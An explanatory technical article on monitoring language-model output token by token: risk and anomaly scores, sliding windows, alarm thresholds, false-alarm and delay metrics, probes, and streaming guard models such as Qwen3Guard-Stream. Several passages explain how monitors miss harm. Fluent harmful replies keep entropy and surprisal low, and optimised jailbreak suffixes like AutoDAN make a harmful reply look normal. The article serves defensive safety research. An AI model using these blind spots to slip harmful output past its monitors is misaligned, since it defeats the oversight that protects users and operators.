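# Monitoring language model output token by token: per-token risk scores, sliding windows and alarm thresholds

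## What a streaming monitor reads, computes and decides

A streaming monitor is a program that checks a language model's output while the model is still producing it. The model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or a fragment of a word. The monitor gives each token a risk score, combines the recent scores into one value, and raises an alarm when that value crosses a threshold. Whoever runs the service decides what happens after an alarm. The software might cut the response off or pass it to a slower and better checker.

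Companies use such monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some users find wording that gets around the training, and occasionally an innocent request draws a harmful reply. Researchers have also built monitors for insults, leaks of private data and mistakes in mathematical reasoning, and these work in much the same way.

### What exists at each step

To produce a token, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

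Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word ("all"), while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. The software adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

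(The word "logit" has a second use in what follows. A detector that answers a yes-or-no question, such as "is this harmful?", has a single logit, and there a logit of zero corresponds to 50%. That is not true of the vocabulary logits above, where the probability of a word depends on all the other words' scores too.)

Each step leaves three things that a monitor can read:

- The probabilities over the next token. These exist before the software picks, so the monitor can work out how surprising a token was at the moment of choice.
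- The activations, which are the vectors of numbers inside the model, one vector for each layer at each token. The activations at a token exist only once the model has taken that token in as input, which happens during the step that computes the probabilities for the following one.
- The text so far, including the prompt.

Anyone who receives the stream can read the text. Reading the vocabulary scores or activations requires access to the software that runs the model, and a firm that rents a model over the internet often gets no activations. Access is fairly easy with an open model. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a generation function that returns the tokens by default and adds the vocabulary scores and "hidden states" (activations) on request. The function returns them only after generation has finished,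 so a live monitor has to read them inside the generation loop.

Operators often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A monitor that reads probabilities must therefore always read them before this adjustment or always after it, or its threshold will be wrong. The monitor may also have to score several tokens at once if the system uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the output, but it makes tokens arrive in bursts.

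### The four stages

Write s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on for the scores of successive tokens. A monitor then works in four stages:

1. Score. It computes the per-token score sₜ, which is higher when the text looks riskier or more abnormal.
2. Combine. It merges the scores up to this point into one value, for instance the average over a window of the last M tokens.
3. Compare. It checks whether the combined value exceeds the threshold.
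4. Act. If so, it raises the alarm, and the service stops the response, sends it for a closer check or calls in a person.

Suppose six tokens score 0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.6, and the threshold is 1. A monitor that looks only at the latest score fires at the fourth token. A monitor that averages the last three scores gets 0.2, 0.6, 1.13 and 1.37 at tokens three to six, so it fires at the fifth. The second monitor is one token slower, but a single stray high score is less likely to trigger it.

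Real designs vary this pattern. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, apply a threshold to each token, count the tokens that exceed it anywhere in the response, and stop the model at the k-th. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, skip the combining stage and raise an alarm at the first score that crosses the threshold. In their design a high score means safe, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. Flipping the sign makes the score match the convention used here.

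With all of these, the decision at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Statisticians call the moment of such an alarm a stopping time. Because the first crossing triggers the alarm, a response sets it off exactly when its highest combined value exceeds the threshold. A long harmless response gives that maximum more chances to be high, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm.

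The alternative is to wait for the whole response and check it once. Li and colleagues call this full detection, and call checking along the way partial detection. Full detection has the easier job, because the meaning of a passage can depend on what follows it: a slur may turn out to be a quotation that the next sentence condemns. But chat services usually show text as the model writes it, and as *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out, parts of the response then reach the user before anyone has checked them. A provider that relies on full detection must either take back text that the user has already read or make the user wait for all of it. (A streaming monitor can leak a few tokens as well, unless the service holds some text back in a buffer.)

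The same detector can use different scores to monitor a response as it streams and to judge it once complete. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for monitoring and steering generation, uses a cumulative risk at each token for streaming and a separate probability computed at the final token for the completed response. Good accuracy on completed responses is therefore not evidence that the streaming alarm works.

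### Abnormal is not the same as harmful

The scoring stage can use two kinds of score. An anomaly score measures how far the text departs from normal text. A risk score comes from a detector trained on examples of harm. This detector can range from a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input to a separate language model.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and formally as a point in a region that has low probability under the distribution of normal data. This definition doesn't mention harm, and it makes an anomaly score depend on the choice of what counts as normal. For example, a paragraph of contract law is unremarkable among legal documents but odd in a chat about football.

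Either score can be high while the other is low. A catalogue number, the name of a Welsh village or a line of nonsense verse is harmless, but almost any model of ordinary text will give it a high anomaly score. Clear, polite instructions for emptying an elderly relative's bank account are harmful, but they consist of common words in a natural order. Once the model has begun to comply, each step is predictable from the previous ones, so the anomaly score stays low throughout.

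Early designers of computer intrusion detectors assumed that malicious activity would look abnormal. Later researchers doubted that this held on busy networks, where legitimate use varies so much. The same doubt applies to a chatbot that writes poems, tax advice and Python code within the same hour.

Anomaly scores are still useful because they need only normal text to set up, whereas a risk score needs labelled examples of harm and can miss kinds of harm that those examples don't include. An anomaly score might detect such harm if the text happens to look unusual. A run of tokens can also be abnormal when no single token is. The review distinguishes these group anomalies from single-point anomalies, and they are one reason to combine scores across tokens before comparing them with a threshold.

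The meaning of an alarm depends on the score that triggered it. An alarm from an anomaly score is a reason to look closer, but cutting off the response on that basis alone would penalize users just for being unusual.

### An artificial example

The calculations use a simple example, a response of 2,000 tokens. Each harmless token has a score drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each harmful token has a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The scores are independent unless stated otherwise. The position and length of the harmful stretch can vary between calculations.

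A single token carries little information here. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two means, misclassifies about 31% of harmless tokens and about 31% of harmful ones. Any useful monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens.

The example is easier than real monitoring in at least two ways. In real text, the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated because the tokens share a sentence and a topic, so ten real tokens usually carry less information than ten independent ones. The builder of a real monitor also does not know in advance how far harmful text will shift the score.

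### False alarms, recall and delay

Now put the simplest possible monitor on this example: no combining, and an alarm at the first token that scores above 3.

A harmless token scores above 3 with probability 0.00135, or about one time in 740. This is the false-alarm rate per token. The false-alarm rate per response is the share of harmless responses on which the monitor fires at least once. For a response of 2,000 tokens with independent scores, it is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 93%.

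The literature uses "false-alarm rate" for both quantities. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, uses it for a rate per observation, while Schirmer and colleagues use it for the share of safe sequences that their monitor flags. Readers should check which meaning is intended before comparing numbers. The formula above also assumes that successive values are independent. Once a monitor averages over a window, neighbouring values share most of their scores and alarms cluster, so it is safer to count the false alarms per response directly.

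The average run length is the mean number of harmless tokens before a false alarm, or between false alarms if the monitor restarts after each one. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, define it as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change ever occurs. Xie and colleagues' false-alarm rate is one divided by this number. In the example, the average run length is about 740 tokens, but 63% of first false alarms come within the first 740 tokens, so the monitor offers less protection than the average suggests.

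Recall, which Schirmer and colleagues call power, is the share of harmful responses or harmful stretches that the monitor catches. In the example, a harmful token's score exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so a harmful stretch of 100 tokens has a 90% chance of containing at least one score above 3.

A monitor's measured recall can depend heavily on whether one counts responses or stretches. Suppose that stretch of 100 tokens begins at token 1,501. The monitor fires somewhere in 99% of such responses, but in 87% of them it has already fired by chance on the harmless text before the stretch. Halme and Koivunen treat any alarm before the change as false, but an evaluation that only checks whether the monitor fired on a harmful response would count it as a success.

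Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common harm is. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a much better monitor, with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, would catch an average of 0.9 harmful responses in every 1,000 and flag about 10 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of a harmful stretch and the alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. If the harmful stretch in the example never ended, the single-token monitor would need 44 harmful tokens on average to fire, including the one that triggers the alarm. With a stretch of only 100 tokens, the average over the stretches it catches is 33, because cases that would have taken longer than 100 tokens are now misses and are left out of the average. A delay figure therefore means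 little without the recall.

Some papers use similar names for measures that count from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm. Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the average fraction of the sequence that has passed when a correct alarm occurs, and *TRACE* reports a "detection position", the position of the first token to cross the threshold divided by the length of the response. Suppose a monitor fires at the 30th harmful token of a 2,000-token response. The detection position is 0.015 if the harm began at the first token but 0.765 if it began at token 1,501, although the user was exposed to the same amount of harmful text in both cases.

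## Scoring tokens from the model's own probabilities

The scores that need the least computation use the next-token probabilities, which the model has to compute anyway. A monitor can turn these into a score with a few lines of arithmetic and no second model. Counting repeated phrases also takes little computation and needs only the text. All of these are anomaly scores, which measure how unusual the output is rather than how risky it is.

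### Log-probability, entropy and repetition

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. It is zero when that probability is 1 and falls as the token becomes less likely. Monitors often use the surprisal, −log p, which is higher for less likely tokens. Perplexity, a common measure for whole passages, is e raised to the power of the average surprisal per token.

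Entropy measures how undecided the model was before the software picked a token. It is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The table gives both scores for two steps with a four-word vocabulary. The uncertain step is the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", and the confident step is invented.

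| | Uncertain step | Confident step |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four words | 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal of the most probable word | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Surprisal of the least probable word | 2.53 | 4.61 |

Entropy and surprisal usually rise and fall together. They diverge when one word has most of the probability but sampling picks an unlikely one. The surprisal then jumps to 4.61 while the entropy stays at 0.17, because entropy does not depend on which word is picked.

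A repetition score typically measures how much of a recent window consists of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that occur more than once. The right count depends on the kind of text. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) found that n-gram coverage over a whole mathematical solution exceeds 0.6 even when the answer is correct, because mathematics keeps reusing the same expressions. The paper measures true loops with a stricter count, the share of the text taken up by the longest block that repeats back to back.

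### Why a confident loop can go undetected

Surprisal is a flawed alarm signal because it is high wherever the model has many reasonable options, as at the start of a story. A builder might try to correct for this by subtracting each token's surprisal from the entropy H at that step, which is the expected surprisal. This gives a score of log p + H for each token. The monitor adds up these scores over the response and raises an alarm if the total is too far from zero.

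Ettifouri and colleagues show that this cannot work as intended. At the uncertain step in the table, the corrected score is +0.39 if the software picks "all", +0.11 for "the", −0.68 for "your" and −1.31 for "that". The average of these scores, weighted by the words' probabilities, is exactly zero. The same holds at every step, because entropy is by definition the average surprisal. The running total is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, whether or not the text is sensible.

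If the model gets stuck repeating one sentence, the monitor's total barely moves. Each token becomes almost certain, so its log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero, and so is their sum. If the next token of the loop has probability 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, the corrected score is about +0.007, and 200 tokens of looping move the total by only 1.4. By comparison, over 200 steps as uncertain as the one in the table, chance alone would give the total a standard deviation of about 7.5.

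The proof assumes that the software samples from the same distribution that the monitor reads. If it doesn't, the corrected score no longer averages zero. For example, the most probable token is never more surprising than average, so under greedy decoding the corrected score is never negative. The total then climbs even on healthy text.

Ettifouri and colleagues also tested synthetic token streams, 100 of each type. The monitor based on log p + H raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and 42% of those with a confident loop, so an alarm was evidence against a loop. They constructed the streams to isolate the mechanism, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the monitor would fail on real text. The 63% is also partly due to the threshold, which came from a bound that does not allow for checking the total repeatedly as the response grows.

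The proof covers only the sum of log-probability and entropy, so the paper's subtitle, which calls token log-probability "the wrong observable", is broader than what the proof establishes. Raw entropy does drop to nearly zero in a loop and stay there, and a monitor could flag very low values. But it would then also flag licence text, famous quotations and a good deal of ordinary code, which are just as predictable. Counting repetitions explicitly is more direct. Ettifouri and colleagues' replacement score weights repetition at 0.7 and sudden rises in entropy at 0.3. With a calibrated detector on top, it caught every constructed loop, as expected, since those loops were verbatim repetition.

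Verbatim loops were uncommon in real text. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit numbers, answered 100 grade-school maths problems. In its wrong answers, the longest back-to-back repeat took up 2.4% of the text on average. Failure to stop was the bigger problem, as 49% of wrong answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, against 6% of correct ones. A plain token counter would have detected much of this failure to stop.

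Entropy may be more useful before a loop begins. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops in reasoning models often follow a surge of high-entropy "reflection" tokens, at which the model reconsiders its work. However, the paper's detector reads activations rather than entropy, and its early warnings were not very reliable. On one model, Phi-4-reasoning, it had an early detection rate of 74% and a false-positive rate of 28%.

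### Finding weak reasoning

The best-known use of these scores is to save computation on hard problems. A common way to raise accuracy is to have a model solve the same problem many times and take a majority vote, which takes a lot of computation when each attempt runs to thousands of tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stops the attempts whose scores suggest low confidence.

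Their per-token measure, token confidence, is the average surprisal of the k most probable tokens. It is high when the model is sure, because a peaked distribution leaves tiny probabilities for the runners-up, and their large surprisals raise the average. With k = 4, the uncertain step in the table has a confidence of 1.59 and the confident step 3.46. The method averages token confidence over a sliding group of the last 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. For each problem, it first runs 16 attempts to the end and uses them to set a threshold. It then cuts off any later attempt whose group average falls below that threshold.

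In its more aggressive setting, the method helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B score 97.9% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A majority vote over 512 full attempts scored 97.1%, and the method used 85% fewer tokens. Some of the saving comes from launching no new attempts once the existing ones largely agree, rather than from the confidence score. Accuracy occasionally fell. On another competition, Qwen3-32B dropped from 93.3% to 92.4%. Fu and colleagues name high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation.

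Wrongly stopping an attempt matters much less here than in monitoring a chat. The aggressive setting aims to keep only the most confident 10% of attempts, so it discards many that were going well. This does no damage when other attempts can supply the answer, but a chat service that cut off responses at the same rate would lose its users.

It is also unclear whether the score measures anything beyond length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, generated 16 attempts at each of 500 maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured how often a correct attempt ranked above an incorrect one at the same problem (50% is chance). Ranking by lowest group confidence achieved 58.5% on competition problems and 62.5% on grade-school ones. Ranking the attempts from shortest to longest did better, at 71.5% and 63.6%. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence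 score that length could explain, the remainder performed at chance on both sets.

The explanation is that a longer attempt has more chances to hit a low point, just as a long harmless response has more chances to set off a false alarm. On the competition problems, cutting off unconfident attempts also did slightly worse than running fewer of them (88.4% against 90.0% at half the full compute). Mallappa used one small model and easier problems than Fu and colleagues did, so this doesn't refute their results on large models. But anyone building a monitor on the lowest or highest value in a response should check whether response length alone would work as well.

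Schirmer and colleagues directly compare a score computed from the model's own probabilities with one from a trained verifier. They tried to flag incorrect solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly weak model that solves 26% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. The first score was the lowest token log-probability in each reasoning step, the most informative summary of the log-probabilities they found. The verifier was a separate model with 7 billion parameters that judges whether each step is correct. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using the log-probability score caught around half of the incorrect solutions, while those using the verifier caught more than 90%.

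Log-probability carries some information here, but not much. A monitor that flagged 30% of solutions at random would catch 30% of the incorrect ones. In 1,000 solutions from this model, 740 would be wrong and 260 right, and log-probability would flag about 370 of the wrong ones and 78 of the right ones. About 83% of the flagged solutions would be wrong, compared with 74% of all solutions. A confidence measure similar to Fu and colleagues', which uses the whole distribution instead of only the chosen token, performed about the same. The verifier's score is better, but the verifier has to run at every step.

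### Spotting optimised attacks

A monitor can also compute these scores for the user's prompt, which the model has to process anyway. Some attackers use a program to search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. Early programs tended to produce gibberish, which a perplexity threshold catches easily, but newer ones also optimise for readability.

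Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested six chat models on 1,012 such attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as the readable attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity could not separate the two groups. The chance that an attack scored higher than a harmless prompt was between 46% and 51%, depending on the model. Scoring each prompt by its most surprising short window, with the best window length for each model, raised this to between 77% and 91%, because an attack with ordinary average perplexity can still contain an unusual stretch of text.

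Alshaalan and Rodrigues also compared surprisal with entropy on one of the models, Llama-2-7B. Surprisal did better both when they scored each prompt by its highest-scoring token (78% against 71%) and when they accumulated the scores along the prompt (92% against 88%). One likely reason is that the model did not write the prompt. The zero-average result above holds only for text that the model samples itself. When someone else chooses the tokens, surprisal can stay above entropy for a long stretch, and entropy alone cannot reveal that gap. They still preferred entropy for their main detector because they could set its normal level from the service's own fixed instructions to the model.

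### Why fluent harmful text looks normal

None of this transfers easily to a fluent harmful response, because its tokens stay predictable once the model has begun to comply. The scores would be more likely to jump if the model broke off and refused.

AutoDAN, one of the attack programs in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test, chooses each token of the suffix partly to raise the probability of a particular harmful reply. This lowers the reply's surprisal, so the better such an attack works, the more normal the reply looks to a monitor that uses the model's own probabilities.

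Research on harmful prompts also suggests that average uncertainty is a poor guide to harm. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at each token of harmful and harmless prompts in three open models. The mean and variance of the entropy carried little signal. Whether entropy tended to rise or fall along the prompt was more informative, but harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in two models and rising entropy in the third. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the final layer, which produces the probabilities an ordinary monitor uses. It also shrank when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in style, so some of it may have reflected style rather than harm.

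Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Safety Instincts* that harmful answers had higher average entropy than refusals. They made 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers out of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 1.16 for harmful answers and 0.48 for refusals. Across the four models, the gap ranged from about 0.6 to 1 standard deviations, so the two groups still overlapped a lot.

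The bigger problem is the comparison with refusals, which are so formulaic ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") that almost anything else a chatbot writes will have higher entropy. A monitor has to separate harmful answers from ordinary helpful ones, and those can have high entropy too, since a recipe or a bedtime story leaves the model with many plausible next words.

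## Scoring tokens with trained detectors

Any score based on the model's own probabilities will miss a harmful answer written in ordinary, predictable words. Catching such an answer requires a detector trained on examples of harm. Most of these detectors are either probes, which use the activations of the model generating the text, or guard models, which use the text itself. Both score every token. Choosing where to get training labels is harder than choosing between the two, because people usually label whole responses without marking which tokens are harmful.

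### Probes and guard models

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

sₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the activation vector at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the logit sₜ into a probability. Suppose the activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which is a probability of 73%.

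Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, and a probe can read several layers at once if their vectors are joined into one. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe on every layer would have about 188,000 weights, compared with billions in the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a probe at Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4 and found that it worked best when it read all the layers. Moving stored activations took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed them inside the training loop and trained several variants of the probe at once.

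A guard model is a separate language model that takes the prompt and the response as text. Many guards classify a text once, after it is finished. A streaming guard scores every token, using a small layer on top of the network called a classification head. The head often uses the same formula as a probe, but its input is the guard's own activations, and training usually adjusts the whole guard rather than just the head. The guard can keep intermediate results from earlier tokens, so it needs to process only the newest one.

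A probe needs access to the internals of the model that is writing, which firms that rent their model often lack. It also works on only one model, because a new version will arrange its activations differently and the builder will have to retrain the probe. A guard model needs only the text, so it can score the output of any model, but it takes much more compute to run. The two models may also split text into tokens differently, so the guard's scores won't always line up with the writing model's tokens.

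### The labelling problem

Li and colleagues built a monitor that counts suspicious tokens. One response in their training data answers a four-part request by sorting some numbers, writing a poem about the ocean, explaining how to break into someone's email and giving a recipe for an omelette. The response as a whole deserves the label "harmful", but if a builder copies that label to every token, the detector will learn from this example to treat harmless words such as "whales" and "spinach" as harmful.

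With enough data, some of this cancels out, because whales also turn up in harmless responses. The problem remains for openings like "Sure, I can help you with that", which start many harmful answers as well as many harmless ones. Depending on what the monitor is for, its builder may want these phrases to score low, because nothing bad has happened yet, or to get a score that reflects what is likely to come next.

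### Labels for individual tokens

The most direct solution is to label individual tokens. People find this tedious and often disagree about the exact word where harm begins, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

Li and colleagues used parts of speech to label individual words as harmful or harmless in their dataset, FineHarm. A language model split each response into sentences and marked the harmful ones. Within those sentences, the researchers labelled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and every other word as harmless. FineHarm has 29,082 prompts with responses, and 12,837 of the responses are harmful. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, the method marked 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words as harmful.

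They then trained the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard model, in versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. During training it has two heads. One scores each token, and the other judges the whole response from its last token. A third term in the loss pushes the two to agree. If H is the probability from the whole-response head and T is the highest token score, the term is

−log(1 − H + H × T).

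If H is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the term is 1.27, a large penalty. If the highest token score is 0.95, the term drops to 0.05. The term does little to penalize high token scores when H is low. At an H of 0.05 it can't exceed about 0.05, so only the ordinary token loss guards against false alarms on harmless responses. Removing the term lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's recall on harmful responses from 97% to 92%.

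After training, the builder throws away the whole-response head. In the main results, four tokens above the threshold were enough to stop a response. The three versions achieved macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5, from the smallest version to the largest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful responses with the F1 for harmless ones.

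The paper's best-known claim is that the monitor does this after processing only the first 18% of tokens on average. This is the average point at which it stopped harmful responses. The monitor has to process a harmless response to the end, since harm could still appear, so the figure doesn't mean that every response can be classified correctly from its first 18%.

There are also reasons to think that the dataset makes early detection easy:

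- Harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly along the responses, so the harm often starts near the beginning. If it started halfway through, no monitor could honestly stop at 18%.
- The prompt gives a lot away, and the monitor reads the prompt. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses came from harmless prompts. A rule that called a response harmful whenever its prompt was harmful would be right for 79% of the dataset without reading a word of the response.
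- The harmless responses to harmful prompts average 163 words, against 416 for the harmful ones. Many of them are presumably refusals, which the first few words usually reveal.
- The researchers kept a harmless response only if the labelling model had found every sentence in it harmless. They started with 29,564 harmless responses and ended with 16,245. The ones they dropped probably include many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms, and the test set comes from what was left.

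Even on this test set, the largest version flagged 2.3% of harmless responses, which would be far too many for a general chat service. The evidence for the token labels is also indirect. The researchers' grammar rule gave a higher macro F1 (97.9) than two other labelling methods (92.8 and 89.9), but these scores measure verdicts on whole responses. They show that the labels are useful for training but don't establish whether the monitor picks out the right words.

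Alibaba's Qwen Team, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), looked instead for the point at which a response turns harmful. Their method takes a response already labelled unsafe and works through it token by token:

1. Several language models continue the response from that token, producing a number of complete versions.
2. An existing guard judges each version. The token passes this step if at least 85% of the versions are unsafe or "controversial", a middle category for content whose status depends on the policy.
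3. A much larger model then judges only the text so far, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
4. The first token that both checks find unsafe becomes the boundary. Tokens before it get the label "safe", and it and all later tokens get the label of the whole response.

The third step is included because some models continue almost any opening harmfully, which would make an innocent one look harmful. The researchers chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

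Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained on these labels. It has one head for the prompt and a second that is applied to each token of the response, and it comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its sister model, which reads complete responses, was trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much streaming reduces accuracy. The table shows average F1 on seven sets of English responses. In these tests, a response is flagged only after two unsafe tokens in a row.

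| Parameters | Reads complete responses | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The loss is two to three points. The scores in both columns are slightly inflated, because the report counts controversial content as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better score, while an operator has to pick one. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters didn't help the streaming version on these tests.

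To test the timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful responses. The guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. However, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that the first unsafe sentence was the first sentence of the response in 91% of cases, so a program that flagged the first token of every response would have scored 91%. The test therefore provides little evidence about responses that begin harmlessly and become harmful later. Qwen3Guard-Stream did worse at monitoring the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and this reasoning tends to be long and informal. It caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such cases.

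Token labels are easier to define for factual errors, because an invented name or date occupies particular words. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the results to spot the made-up ones. The probes achieved an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a genuine one, so guessing would get 0.5.) An adapted form of semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much they differ in meaning, achieved 0.71. The main limitation is that the probes were not trained to catch false sentences in which every name and date is real.

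### Labels for whole responses

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe without token labels. They used synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with one label per conversation, and changed the loss function so that the probe could learn which tokens matter.

The standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier is cross-entropy. If the probe gives a probability p of harm, the loss is −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when it is "harmless". Suppose two responses share an opening, but one goes on to give instructions for making a nerve agent and the other explains how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning. The probe receives the same activations throughout the opening, so it must give the same p for both. The two losses at each of these tokens add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5.

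So ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score of the harmless opening towards 50%. More generally, it pushes an opening's score towards the share of training responses with that opening that turn out harmful. That share would be a reasonable forecast if the training data had the same mix as real traffic, but builders usually include far more harm than real users ask for. Training this way also leaves little gap between the monitor's scores for ordinary openings and its scores for actual harm.

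The softmax-weighted loss fixes this by giving the tokens of a response unequal weights:

L = Σ wₜ × CE(y, zₜ), with wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ).

CE is the cross-entropy, y is the label of the whole conversation and zₜ is the probe's logit at token t. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. The weights are a softmax over all the scored tokens j of the response, so they add up to 1. Tokens with high logits get most of the weight, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor them. As τ approaches zero, only the highest logit counts. When τ is very large, all tokens count equally and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

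Suppose the two responses are each 20 tokens long and share the first 10. The probe already scores the last 10 well, with a logit of +4 (98%) for the nerve agent recipe and −4 (2%) for the medical explanation. The table gives the total loss over both responses for two ways of scoring the shared opening, leaving out the averaging over 16 tokens.

| Score for the opening | Ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over tokens | Softmax-weighted loss |
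|---|---|---|
| 50% (logit 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2% (logit −4) | 2.04 | 0.04 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the opening is scored at 50%, because a low score there adds a large loss in the harmful response. With the softmax weights, a low score adds almost no loss, because the recipe's logits are so much higher that the ten opening tokens together get about 0.03% of the weight in that response. In the harmless response, the weights must still add up to 1, so any token with a logit well above the rest gets a large weight, and training pushes its score down.

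The same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If one token of a harmless 20-token response has a logit of +4 and the other 19 have logits of −4, the ordinary average loss is only 0.22, but the weighted loss is 3.99. A streaming monitor needs this heavy penalty because one high score is enough to trigger the alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried training on the highest score alone, using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This did worse than the softmax weighting, and so did a version that moved gradually from ordinary cross-entropy to the maximum. They suggest that training on the maximum is hard because only the highest-scoring token affects the update.

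The probe was tested on about 7,000 conversations from people paid to get past the safeguards, with the threshold set so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than an external classifier built on a small internal model and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about three times as large. Removing either the softmax weighting or the averaging over 16 tokens made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. Training used about a quarter of the available conversations, and adding more didn't help.

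These results are impressive for such a simple detector, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. That is a problem for a weapons monitor, which should leave chemistry students alone. A threshold set on WildChat may hide this problem, because most WildChat users aren't asking about chemistry. The probe was also trained and tested only on weapons, so it's unclear how well the method works for vaguer kinds of harm, like harassment or bad medical advice.

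The loss also does not reward early alarms. A probe can satisfy it by scoring the last paragraph of a recipe high and everything before it low. The test would not reveal this, because it counted an attack as blocked if the probe fired at any point, even after the dangerous part. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Anyone who uses the method to cut responses off early should separately measure the delay before the alarm.

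### Forecasts from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues, who built StreamGuard, think a monitor should try to predict harm rather than wait for it. For example, a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing dangerous yet. The Qwen Team's method would probably label it safe, because the judge in the third step considers only the text so far. StreamGuard would give it a high score if most of its likely continuations are harmful.

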